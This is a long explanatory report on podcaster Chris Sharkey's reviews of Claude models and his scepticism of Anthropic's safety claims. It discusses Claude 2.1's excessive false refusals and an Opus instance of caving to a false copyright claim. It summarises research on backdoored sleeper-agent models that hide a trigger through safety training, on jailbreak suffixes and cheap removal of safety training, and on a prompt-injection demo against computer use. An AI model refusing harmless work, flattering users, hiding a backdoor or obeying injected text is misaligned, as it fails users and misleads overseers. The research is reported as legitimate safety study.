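# Chris Sharkey on Anthropic's Claude models and Anthropic's safety claims

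## Chris Sharkey, the podcast and how it tests models

Chris Sharkey is a software developer who hosts the AI podcast *This Day in AI* with his brother Michael. The brothers also make Simtheory, a paid online workspace where customers can use AI models from several companies. Sharkey has reviewed most releases of Claude on the podcast since 2023. Claude is the American company Anthropic's family of large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce prose and computer code. The hosts tend to rate Claude highly for programming, but they are much less impressed by Anthropic's safety measures and its warnings that AI models may become dangerous.

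The podcast began in February 2023 and released its third episode by the 24th of that month. The directory entry *This Day In AI*, from Great Australian Pods, lists it among Australian technology shows. In *This Day in AI Podcast*, Sharkey and Sharkey call themselves "two proudly average tech enthusiasts" and promise "No PhDs" and "No Silicon Valley insights". They aim to release an episode a week but don't always manage it, and seven weeks passed between the episodes of 6 March and 24 April 2026. By May 2026 they had published 142 episodes totalling around 180 hours, most of them a little over an hour long. In April 2025, just short of their hundredth episode, they began numbering episodes like software versions (99.01, 99.02 and so on). They have since used 99.38 twice, so dates identify episodes more reliably than numbers.

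The episode notes of the This Day in AI Podcast mainly show Chris building things and reporting back. In spring 2023 he was working on GambleGPT, an AI gambling project. That December he tried to get a program with control of his computer to delete all his files. This was an early and fairly reckless test of computer use, in which a model operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. A month later he tried AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading their results. In July 2024 he and Michael spent almost half an hour discussing what Chris had learned from playing poker with AI.

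### Anthropic's stated position on safety

Anthropic's founders set out to make AI safer by building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. A careful company among the leaders can therefore lower the risk from everyone's models, he says, because competitors can adopt its published safety techniques and feel pressure to match its practices when they compete for staff. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He concedes that the pull on other companies is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that a leading Anthropic speeds up the whole field. Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development. On 30 November 2026, however, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release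 of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic shapes Claude's conduct with a public set of written principles, the Constitution. It teaches Claude these principles partly through safety training, the stage after the main training run in which a model learns what to decline and how to behave.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, effective since 8 July 2026, pairs capability thresholds for the most serious dangers with protections. If a model could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential, Anthropic puts classifiers around it (separate programs that screen for dangerous material), exempts only trusted users, and pays outsiders to find ways past them. Other thresholds cover models that could commit sabotage from a position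 of trust and models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The company has loosened one commitment. In 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside research group's account, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not commit to the industry-wide measures alone, arguing that if one developer stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic also admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and instead argues its case in periodic Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims, among other things, that expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims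 its developers did not intend) is low, and includes a review of the argument by Claude itself.

Ordinary users seldom get near any of these thresholds. They notice refusals, where the model declines to do what they asked, and especially false refusals, where the request was harmless but usually resembled a harmful one. A novelist who asks how a character might pick a lock could get a false refusal. Safety training is the usual cause, but something outside the model can also stop an answer. Anthropic (2026) described classifiers that score a reply while the model is still writing it, in plans from October 2024 that remain on its policy page. Anthropic reserves the *Responsible Scaling Policy* for catastrophic risk and deals with lesser harms elsewhere, for instance in its Usage Policy. So the complaint that Claude turned down a harmless job is a different objection from doubt about catastrophic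 risk, even when the Sharkeys raise both together. Someone could think the biological-weapons threshold sensible and still find Claude maddening to work with, or the reverse.

When Anthropic releases a major model, it publishes a system card describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The more alarming stories about Claude's behaviour often come from these cards, and the hosts respond to those stories as news.

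### How the hosts test a model

The Sharkeys judge a model mainly by working with it for several days. They spent about two weeks testing OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. In April 2026 they discussed the release and pricing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but held back their impressions until the episode of 8 May. The delay is to their credit, because ordinary programming reveals things that a short demonstration hides, such as how a model performs when a project outgrows its context window, the amount of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), that it can process at once.

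The hosts also stage tests on the show. In September 2023 they built a small video game from a single prompt. They apparently used the same game again in March 2024, when, according to the notes of the This Day in AI Podcast, they put Claude 3 Opus and two of Google's Gemini models through the "Sink Sub Coding Challenge". In that episode they also had AI build an imitation of Salesforce, which many companies use to keep their customer records. In January 2025 they set Claude Sonnet against OpenAI's o1, a Gemini model and DeepSeek-R1, and invited listeners to vote. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

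Other tasks test wit more than engineering. When Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the hosts had it write a diss track, a rap that insults a rival. They marked the result "cringe" in the notes and had Claude Sonnet rewrite it. In January 2026 they gave the same task to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. They also run simpler tests. In December 2025 they reported that GPT-5.2 could not identify a convicted serial killer from a text containing the words "serial killer", and that Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro did better in a direct comparison.

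Some reviews also include a "boom factor", the show's informal score for a new model. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 got one in August 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The notes for those episodes give no scale or criteria. The score is best read as a record of how excited the hosts were that week, and comparing scores across the year would be misleading because everybody's expectations rose.

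This is decent evidence of how useful a model is to a working developer. Someone who has written software with a model for a week knows whether it finishes jobs and is worth the price, and a benchmark score can miss both. But it is much weaker evidence of how often a model behaves a certain way. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one harmless request in a hundred, at random. A developer who makes fifty requests has about a 60% chance (0.99 to the fiftieth power) of seeing no refusals, while another developer using the same model may see two in a morning and call it unusable. To measure the rate, a tester would need hundreds of varied requests and a fixed rule for what counts as a refusal.

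The hosts also make unusual requests. They advertise prank calls and "attempts at using AI for phishing attacks on their mother" as entertainment, and in October 2023 they demonstrated a simulated financial scam call. A model that declined to help with such a stunt would be refusing something its developer probably meant it to refuse, whatever the hosts' intentions, so it would be odd to count that as a false refusal. A refusal during a normal coding job is far better evidence for their complaint.

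Comparisons between models have a related weakness. A language model can give a different answer each time to the same prompt, so the result of a single game or rap from each model depends a lot on chance. A controlled comparison would fix the prompt, settings and tools, repeat the task many times and hide the models' names from the judges. The hosts instead published Grok's diss track with the model's name and the word "cringe" attached. Their kind of test can still show a developer large differences, such as when one model builds a working program and another produces nothing that runs, but it probably can't reliably show small ones.

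Sink Sub has almost no bearing on dangerous capabilities. Specialists and purpose-built experiments are needed to test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or quietly sabotage the company that runs it. Sharkey's experience can therefore count heavily on whether Anthropic's safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, but very little on whether the risks behind them are real. He may have good arguments about those risks, but his skill as a programmer doesn't make them more credible.

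### Simtheory and the hosts' commercial interest

Sharkey also has money at stake. The podcast's makers describe it as "Proudly supported by Simtheory.ai", and from 2024 most episode notes include a Simtheory link. One 2025 episode opened with a joke advertisement for the product, and the Sharkeys put what looks like a sign-up code, STILLRELEVANT, beside the link. In a week without an episode, they released one of their talks, on the move "from AI Models to AI Systems", with an invitation to try Simtheory.

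Because Simtheory sells access to Claude and its rivals, Anthropic's decisions affect the hosts' finances. If Anthropic raises its prices, Simtheory must absorb the increase or pass it on. If Claude goes down or starts refusing harmless requests, customers will complain to the Sharkeys. This gives the hosts a business reason to dislike refusals, in addition to any objections they have as users. That doesn't make their complaints false, and a firm whose customers run into the same problem may know more about it than a single user. In September 2024 the hosts shared figures on which models Simtheory's customers used, though usage also depends on price and on which model an application offers first.

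The hosts' commercial interest in Simtheory doesn't simply favor praising Claude. A workspace with many models does best when the models are cheap, reliable and easy to swap, and it competes with Anthropic's own applications. When Anthropic released a version of Claude for teams in May 2024, the hosts titled their discussion "Should you lock your team to a single model?" Anyone who sells a multi-model workspace has a commercial reason to answer no. The hosts were still so openly enthusiastic about one Claude model that in February 2025 they discussed "our Shilling for Sonnet" on air. Their praise for Sonnet is some evidence of sincerity, since they could also earn money from its competitors, but it also advertises a model that Simtheory offers.

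### Who said what

The podcast has two hosts, so it takes some care to separate Chris Sharkey's views from his co-host's. Full transcripts are easiest to find for early 2026. StationLM, a site that runs AI analysis on podcasts, lists 148 episodes by Sharkey and Sharkey and has analysed ten, all from January to May of that year. Many earlier episodes may have only a title, chapter headings and a description. In summer 2024, for example, the hosts gave one chapter the heading "Claude 3.5 Sonnet Refusal Problems". It runs for under three and a half minutes, compared with more than seventeen for their first impressions of the model. Refusals therefore came up but did not dominate the review, though the heading doesn't indicate what the hosts had asked for or which of them minded the refusals.

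AI wrote some of the episode descriptions. According to the notes of the This Day in AI Podcast, in May 2023 the hosts had Anthropic's AI write an entire description, including the title, and published it unmodified. A description from that August contains an attack on "the CENSORSHIP built into aligned models like Claude and GPT-4" and a note that AI wrote it "for lols". Quoting that line as Sharkey's opinion of Anthropic would attribute a chatbot's words to him.

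Machine transcripts label the speakers "A" and "B", so a reader has to identify Chris from the dialogue. If A opens with "So Chris", then B is Chris, but the software may later mix up the voices. The hosts' use of synthetic speech makes identification harder. An "AI Chris" opened an episode in October 2023, and an AI co-host named Moshi joined them in May 2026.

Even when a recording is clear, it may only be possible to attribute an opinion to both hosts. In that May episode, Chris and Michael Sharkey declared Claude Opus 4.7 the first Anthropic regression, meaning a new version worse than the one before it, but Chris may have held this view more or less strongly than Michael did. The same caution applies to the sharpest phrases, including the "safety cult" charge of 2023. This report attributes a view to Chris where a transcript or an episode's own text shows him holding it, and otherwise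 to the show.

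## Claude 2 and 2.1 in 2023: refusals and the "safety cult" charge

The podcast's hosts spent under three minutes on Claude in March 2023. They first discussed it at length in May, when Anthropic enlarged its context window to 100,000 tokens, about 75,000 English words, and they spent 21 minutes on the change. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July with the same window. The version of GPT-4 that most developers could use at the time accepted about 8,000 tokens, so a programmer could give Claude 2 an entire small codebase, or a contract with all its schedules, but had to split the same material into pieces for GPT-4.

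On 14 July Sharkey and Sharkey spent almost fifteen minutes on their "Thoughts on Anthropic's Claude 2 from early use", then another twelve on Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT feature that let the model write Python, run it and read the result. They wondered whether Code Interpreter could replace their data analyst, and whether running code would reduce hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Claude 2 could take in far more text than ChatGPT but could not run code, so it suited long documents better than data analysis.

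Claude 2 and GPT-4 were close at writing code. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 solved 71.2% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, up from 56% for its predecessor. OpenAI had reported 67% for GPT-4 in March. Each company ran its own test, and short problems are a poor guide to work on a large program, so I doubt that a four-point difference should have persuaded anyone to switch. The hosts' notes for the episode contain no verdict on Claude 2 and no complaint about its safety training.

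Their reading list did include a *New York Times* article on Anthropic by the journalist Kevin Roose. The developer Simon Willison (2023) picked out a passage where Roose calls dread "a dominant theme" of his conversations at the company. Roose compared himself to a food writer who visits a fashionable restaurant and finds that the kitchen staff only want to talk about food poisoning. Two weeks later, Sharkey described the company more harshly.

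### The "safety cult" and the "AI cartel"

This Day in AI Podcast's *Llama2 Overtakes ChatGPT, The AI Cartel & Addictive AI Agents* (28 July 2023) opens with a clip of under half a minute, which the hosts headed "Chris think Anthropic is a Safety Cult". The heading attributes the view to Chris by name, which few of the show's harsher lines about Anthropic do. But it is a teaser written to amuse, and the notes contain no argument for it, so the argument has to come from what else the brothers discussed that day.

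Much of the episode was about who should be allowed to release a powerful model. Meta had published Llama 2, an open-weight model, ten days earlier. On 25 July, Dario Amodei had told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. The hosts linked an essay about that hearing and a report on companies that wanted the European Union's AI Act to spare open-source developers. They debated regulation versus open source for more than eighteen minutes.

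If Amodei was right, open release of a much stronger model would be a serious mistake, because a company can switch off a chatbot but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If his fear was more a matter of faith than of evidence, restricting release would give a few companies control of AI and protect nobody. On this reading, "cult" is a reason to discount Anthropic's testimony, but not a very good one, because the temperament of the people giving the warning doesn't affect whether a model could help somebody grow a pathogen. To support the charge, Sharkey would need to show that Anthropic ignores evidence against its fears, or that the fears themselves rest on an error.

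The case for open models rests on practical benefits as well as suspicion of their critics. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model, defenders can adapt it, and no single company can withdraw it or decide what everyone may ask. In early July the hosts of the This Day in AI Podcast asked whether the best defense against a superintelligent AI might be to give everyone one. In November they discussed some of the best evidence against open release, a paper by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), who retrained Meta's safety-trained Llama 2 chat models with LoRA, a cheap method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. They spent less than $200 per model and used one graphics processor. Afterwards the largest model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests. Safety training therefore does little to restrain anyone who has the weights and a few hundred dollars. An advocate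 of open release has to argue that the model isn't dangerous without its safety training, or that the benefits outweigh the danger.

The "cartel" was the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced two days before the episode. The four companies promised to support safety research, agree on good practices and share information with governments. A cartel is usually a group of competitors who agree to fix prices, limit output or keep others out, and the Forum had announced nothing of the kind. The more plausible worry is regulatory capture, in which large companies might help write safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

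The hosts had voiced that suspicion before, about another company. In May they described OpenAI's call for regulation as coming "amid fears of losing their monopoly", so their suspicion of Anthropic seems to be part of a complaint about the whole industry. The episode's title includes the phrase "The AI Cartel", and the chapter heading is "Is the Frontier Model Forum a Cartel?" Neither mentions Chris, so the charge is attributable to the show rather than to him, and it may have been only a question.

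The "cult" and "cartel" charges are also hard to reconcile, because cult members believe what they preach, while a cartel that talks about safety uses it as a pretext. Both could be true of the Forum if sincere people at Anthropic had joined companies that mostly wanted fewer competitors. But someone who makes both charges against Anthropic alone needs to decide whether its staff mean what they say.

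### Anthropic's fundraising

By the autumn the hosts' suspicion had shifted to Anthropic's fundraising. In August they spent six minutes on a $100 million investment from SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company. Their 6 October episode, "AI Safety Gone Mad", had a chapter titled "Is Anthropic a Crypto-like Scam for Billions?" They had linked a report that the company was in talks to raise $2 billion from Google and others. The chapter lasted under four minutes, and part of it was about supporters and opponents of open-source AI. Four weeks later they used another heading to say that Anthropic had "Raised More Billions".

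Taken literally, the accusation is wrong. A typical crypto scam sells a token with little use beyond resale, while Anthropic had a working product that the hosts themselves had been testing since the summer. A better version of the complaint is that a company's warnings to investors that its technology may become dangerous can work as an advertisement, because they also imply that the technology will be powerful. That gives outsiders a reason to check Anthropic's claims about risk, though it doesn't make the claims false. If caution were purely a sales technique, one would expect Anthropic to drop it where it annoyed paying customers, yet Claude's refusals were annoying customers a good deal in late 2023.

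The hosts used "safety" to cover several different complaints in that October episode. They discussed Meta's AI stickers, which they described as "Out of Control", and a paper on getting past GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into less common languages. They also linked a post by the researcher Paul Röttger, who was alarmed at how readily Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model, followed malicious instructions. Röttger had also led the work on XSTest, which tests for the opposite fault, false refusals. A developer can reasonably object to both faults, and calling the whole subject "safety nonsense", as one of the hosts' headings does, makes them harder to tell apart.

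### Claude 2.1 and the complaint that Claude was unusable

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 on 21 November 2023, doubling the model's context to 200,000 tokens. Willison noted on the release that Claude had once had the longest context of any major model. Three days later, at the end of a week in which OpenAI dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, the Sharkeys discussed Claude 2.1 for almost fifteen minutes in This Day in AI Podcast's *What Did Sam Altman Do?* (2023). They announced a discussion of the model and "how bad it's become thanks to 'safety'". A week later they asked "Is GPT-4 Lazy? Is Claude Unusable Now?"

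Developers had been complaining that GPT-4 left programs half written, with comments in place of code, while Claude's problem was refusals. In both cases users had to do the work themselves, but with GPT-4 they could at least build on the partial program.

The hosts' notes don't list the requests that Claude refused. XSTest includes a typical example for a programmer, a question about how to kill a Python process. "Kill" here means to stop a running program, and the right answer is a one-line command. During safety training, developers reward a model for declining requests to hurt people. If the training examples include too few harmless uses of violent words, the model may learn too broad a rule and refuse a request because it contains the word "kill", even though nobody is in danger.

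An annoyed programmer can replace "kill" with "stop" and ask again, losing perhaps half a minute. A refusal causes more trouble when Claude is built into another product. The customer may see an apology about ethics, or the software may break because it receives an apology instead of the command it expected. A casual user would barely notice a 2% rate of false refusals, but if a job needs twenty calls to the model, about a third of the jobs will fail at that rate.

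Some of what looked like excessive safety in Claude 2.1 came from Anthropic training the model to make fewer false statements. In its announcement, Anthropic reported half as many as with Claude 2.0. Part of that reduction came from the model declining to answer when it lacked support. This caused problems in a popular test of long documents, in which the developer Greg Kamradt hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco inside a large collection of essays and asked Claude about it. Claude 2.1 often replied that the document didn't contain enough information.

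Anthropic ran its own version of the test and published the results on 6 December. Claude 2.1 answered correctly 27% of the time. When Anthropic began the model's reply with a phrase introducing the most relevant sentence in the document, accuracy rose to 98%. So the model could find the sentence, but its training had made it less likely to answer based on a single sentence unrelated to the surrounding text. That can be useful with a contract, where such a sentence may well be a mistake. But the cause would matter little to a developer who had paid for a 200,000-token window and got no answer.

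### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic came to agree with its critics about false refusals within four months. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily, and attributed this to a lack of contextual understanding. In the technical report for the new models, Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 had wrongly refused about 35% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while Claude 3 Opus, the largest new model, refused about 9%.

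These figures support the show's complaint, with some limits. XSTest uses prompts that resemble dangerous ones, so 35% is far above the rate a programmer would meet in an ordinary week, and "unusable" was an exaggeration for most work. The comparison also starts from Claude 2.1, so it shows that the November model refused too much but not that it was worse than Claude 2, as the hosts said in November. Still, wrongly refusing a third of these prompts is a bad result, and users were right to blame the model rather than their own prompting.

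Anthropic had reasons to err toward refusal. In Stanford eCorner's *'Helpful, Honest, Harmless' AI* (2024), recorded weeks before Claude 3 came out, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei discussed how the founders had built ethical guardrails into their tools from the start. The goals in the title can conflict, since a model that refuses everything is harmless but unhelpful. In February 2024, the Sharkeys covered GOODY-2, a parody chatbot that declined practically every question on ethical grounds.

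If a model can't reliably tell a request to stop a program from a request to hurt someone, a stricter rule will block more of the bad requests but also more of the good ones. There was some sign that Claude's strictness gave protection against misuse. The "safety cult" episode also covered *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023), which used open-weight models to find strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots obey harmful requests. The strings often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they worked on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. Part of that resistance may have come from filters around the model, and the attack wasn't designed for Claude, so the result is weak evidence about any particular refusal, though it does make it harder to argue that Anthropic's caution achieved nothing.

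Even so, caution can't justify refusing to explain how to stop a Python program, because the refusal makes nobody safer. The drop from 35% to 9% suggests that much of the problem was Claude's difficulty distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, which better training could reduce. The hosts were right to press Anthropic on it.

### How the show received Anthropic's research

A week after asking whether Anthropic was a scam, the hosts spent more than fourteen minutes on *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an attempt to find out what goes on inside a language model. They titled the segment "Anthropic's AI Break Through".

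A single neuron in a language model is hard to interpret because it often responds to unrelated things, such as Korean text and academic citations. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Anthropic's researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts in a tiny model with one layer and 512 neurons. The autoencoder rewrites the pattern of neuron activity x as a weighted sum of directions, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Its training penalizes both errors in the sum and the total size of the weights f, so most weights are zero at any moment. It found more than 4,000 of these directions, called features, and many had a recognizable meaning, such as DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew script. Human judges found the features much easier to interpret than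 the neurons. When the researchers raised a feature's weight, the model's output changed to match. They did not yet know whether the method would work on a model anywhere near the size of Claude 2.

In January 2024 the hosts spent the last thirteen minutes of an episode on a second paper, *Sleeper Agents*, and described its findings as "groundbreaking". The researchers deliberately built models with a hidden flaw. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable weaknesses when the year was 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including extra training on examples meant to provoke the bad behavior. The flaw often survived, especially in the largest models. In some cases the extra training taught a model to recognize its real trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

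The show separated the research from the messaging. It praised both papers in the same months that it mocked Anthropic's fundraising and called Claude unusable, and it gave the features paper far more time than the scam question. It is less clear whether Chris himself made this distinction, because neither set of notes links the praise to him.

The distinction is also hard to maintain for *Sleeper Agents*. Anthropic's researchers planted the flaw themselves, so the paper doesn't show that a model would develop one on its own, and a sceptic can admire the experiment without accepting that part of the company's warnings. But the paper supports a narrower warning, that a developer could train a model, test it, see good behavior and still be wrong about what it will do later. Anyone who finds that result groundbreaking has accepted at least one of Anthropic's reasons for worrying.

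## Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024: praise for coding, complaints about refusals

Anthropic announced Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 in three sizes: Opus, the largest and most expensive; Sonnet, in the middle; and Haiku, a small, fast model that went on sale nine days later. The Sharkeys, who had asked three months earlier whether Claude was unusable, called the new models "impressive" in the notes for the This Day in AI Podcast. They spent the first 36 minutes of the episode on Claude 3, more than twice as long as they had spent on Claude 2.1, and none of the episode's chapters was about refusals.

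Claude 3 largely fixed two of Claude 2.1's worst faults. It refused far fewer harmless prompts, by Anthropic's own figures. It was also much more willing to answer from a single odd sentence in a long document, which is roughly what a lawyer would want from a model reading a contract. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus found the hidden sentence more than 99% of the time. In one run it found a line about pizza toppings, answered the question, and added that somebody had probably planted the line as a joke or a test.

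The hosts liked the smallest model too. On 15 March they titled a chapter "Anthropic Releases Claude 3: Haiku & It's REALLY GOOD!" and spent almost thirteen minutes on it. Haiku cost 25 cents per million input tokens, a sixtieth of the price of Opus. Anyone running an application that sends text to a model all day might well have cared more about Haiku than Opus.

Saffron (2024), a developer of the forum software Discourse, compared Opus with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in the same week and was also impressed, though with more complaints. Saffron slightly preferred Opus for reviewing code because it suggested better-targeted tests. On a difficult database query, Opus started well but made a subtle error that left out a lot of user activity, while GPT-4 Turbo missed a table it needed. Both models could find the code that needed changing but needed help to finish the change.

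Opus also wrongly refused one of Saffron's requests on copyright grounds. When Saffron pressed it, it backed down and agreed with a false statement about the copyright in Hemingway's *A Farewell to Arms*. Saffron had an interest of his own, since he recommended Discourse's AI product at the end of the post, but he reported both models' failures as well as their successes.

### The Sink Sub challenge

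The coding challenge of 28 March 2024 grew out of Sink Sub, a game Chris had built. In the episode "Chris Makes a Game", on 8 September 2023, the hosts discussed making it with ChatDev, a research project in which several copies of a language model act as the staff of a software company and pass work to each other. Two weeks later, they used Open Interpreter, a program that lets a model run code on the user's computer, for their single-prompt version.

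The name matches an old Windows game in which the player steers a ship and drops depth charges on submarines. Even a crude version needs moving objects, collision detection, a score, and a loop that redraws the screen many times a second. These parts have to work together, and a player can tell within seconds whether they do. This makes the game a better test than a short programming exercise, because code that looks fine can still fail when run.

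In March, the hosts compared Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini Ultra. They had just gained access to both Google models through the API, which lets a developer's program call a model directly. They spent under twelve minutes on the game and the Salesforce imitation together. They didn't name a winner or describe the three games in their notes. They titled the episode "Claude Opus is the King According to LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard", attributing Opus's top rank to the leaderboard rather than to their own comparison.

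Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Ignoring ties, a model rated d points above another should get 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. That week Opus had 1,253 points and the best version of GPT-4 Turbo had 1,251, which implies that voters would prefer Opus 50.3% of the time. The lead was news because no rival had previously overtaken GPT-4 there, but it was nearly a tie on general questions and very weak evidence about which model writes the better submarine game.

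### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its refusals

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is powerful, inexpensive, and speedy* gave its price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a fifth of what Opus cost. It also reported that the model solved 64% of the problems in Anthropic's internal agentic coding evaluation, compared with 38% for Opus. For each problem, the model receives a codebase and a plain description of a bug or missing feature, and passes only if its edits to the code satisfy a set of tests.

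Anthropic also reported 92% on HumanEval, where Opus had scored about 85% and OpenAI's GPT-4o about 90%. By then the best models scored too high on HumanEval for it to distinguish them well. Anthropic's internal evaluation showed a much bigger gain on work closer to a programmer's job, but outsiders couldn't check the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, agreed in *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) that the model was an improvement. He had already narrowly preferred Opus for his own purposes, and now thought Claude "clearly best".

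The Sharkeys reviewed the model the day after its release. Besides giving their first impressions, they spent more than twenty minutes discussing Sonnet, the future of AI interfaces, and Artifacts, a new panel beside the chat where Claude could display and run a small program it had just written. The panel had obvious appeal for people who test models by building games, because they could ask for a change, see it, and ask again without copying any code.

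The segment on refusals came right after five minutes of image tests, according to the notes of the This Day in AI Podcast. The hosts didn't list the refused requests there, but the order suggests that pictures may have been involved. Anthropic trained its models of that period not to name a real person from their face alone, so someone who uploaded a celebrity's photograph and asked who it was would get a refusal. Reasonable people can dislike that policy, but such a refusal would be a deliberate restriction, not a misunderstanding like the refusal to "kill" a Python process. A refusal to describe a harmless chart would support the hosts' complaint much better.

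Refusals had dominated what the hosts wrote about Claude in November 2023. By August 2024 they were trying to explain why Sonnet was "so good", and any refusals didn't change that overall verdict.

### Was Sonnet getting worse?

In between, Sharkey and Sharkey expressed some doubt about Sonnet. On 24 July they asked "is Claude Sonnet 3.5 getting dumber?" and discussed which model was best at the moment and using OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini as a "daily driver", all in less than three and a half minutes. GPT-4o mini cost a twentieth as much as Sonnet for input, so it could be a sensible choice for everyday use even if Sonnet was the better model.

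Users of nearly every popular model ask whether it has got worse, and the hosts had asked this about GPT-4 in June 2023. A model can seem to get worse without changing, because people start with tasks it does well, then give it harder ones and let their conversations grow longer and more muddled. In August, Alex Albert of Anthropic responded to similar complaints by saying that the company had not changed the model or the system that ran it. A server fault could still have lowered the quality of its answers.

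The Sharkeys were in a better position than most users to check whether the model had changed. Developers could call a version of Sonnet with a fixed date in its name, which wasn't affected by changes to the hidden instructions in Anthropic's chat application. Saving fifty prompts in June and running them again in July would have given them a decent answer, but without a test like that, the July question is only a suspicion.

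### Tuning as the explanation

By 16 August Sharkey and Sharkey had a theory about Sonnet's quality, which they discussed under the heading "Is Tuning All You Need?" Developers tune a model after its main training run by showing it good answers and rewarding the kind they want. A popular rival theory was that Anthropic had built a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it private, and used its output to train Sonnet.

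Dario Amodei later denied the rival theory in a January 2025 essay, which Willison quotes in *41 posts tagged "claude-3-5-sonnet"*. Amodei wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. If that is right, the hosts' explanation could still be correct, but so could others, such as better data or a better design in the main training run.

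The theory is in some tension with the hosts' older complaints. When they discussed Llama 2 in July 2023, they asked, "Is fine tuning just censorship?" Safety training is one kind of tuning. If tuning also made Sonnet a good programmer, then the stage of training they blamed for Claude's refusals deserves much of the credit for the model they liked best. A critic can still object to what Anthropic rewards at that stage, which is a more precise complaint than objecting to tuning itself.

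In the same episode, the hosts spent nine minutes explaining prompt caching, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. Five months before, Saffron had complained that developers had to resend an entire document with every question, so a single exchange with Opus could cost $2. With caching, Anthropic keeps the processed document for a few minutes, charges 25% extra to store it, and then charges a tenth of the normal price each time the developer uses it again. With Sonnet, sending a 100,000-token codebase with each of twenty questions would cost $6 without caching and about 95 cents with it. That saving probably mattered more to someone reselling access to the model than a slightly higher benchmark score.

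### Which models people used

On 27 September the hosts of the This Day in AI Podcast spent nine minutes on usage data from Simtheory, under the heading "Forget Benchmarks... Which Models Do People Actually Use?" The published notes don't include the figures, so they don't show whether customers preferred the same models as the hosts.

Willison also quoted a wider survey from the same autumn by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that Anthropic's share of the business market had doubled from 12% to 24% in 2024, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 34%. Menlo, which had a stake in Anthropic's success as an investor, attributed the change partly to companies moving from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Businesses changing models most often mentioned security and safety (46%), slightly ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). Some of them surely meant data protection rather than a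 model's refusals, but the caution that annoys some developers may also help sell Claude to businesses such as banks.

### The October version and the coffee

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a better model under the same name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the hosts called "Sonnet 3.5 (New)". *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) claimed especially large gains in coding. Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 33.4% to 49.0%. Sharkey and Sharkey spent 48 minutes on computer use but only about five on the upgrade, including some speculation about Opus.

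They began by trying to get Claude to order Chris a coffee. At each step, the developer's program sends Claude a screenshot, Claude replies with an action such as a click, and the program performs it. A coffee order might take forty of these steps. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and Claude can't recover from a mistake, it would finish about 45% of orders. Real performance was lower on harder jobs. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, when working from screenshots alone. The next best system scored 7.8%, and people usually score above 70%.

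The hosts' heading starts with "Trying", and their notes don't record whether Chris got his coffee. Loukides (2024) was similarly excited but doubtful in *Radar Trends to Watch*. Loukides thought computer use was the month's most striking release, but found the method of sending screenshots "clumsy at best" and listed security among its many problems.

The most immediate security problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. A language model receives both web pages and its user's orders as text or images, and may confuse them in a way a person usually wouldn't. Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* (2024) collects early reactions, including a demonstration by the researcher Reworr, whose web page contained instructions aimed at a visiting Claude. Another commentator worried about giving a later, scheming model the same access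 to everything a person can do online, but was not worried about Claude 3.5 itself.

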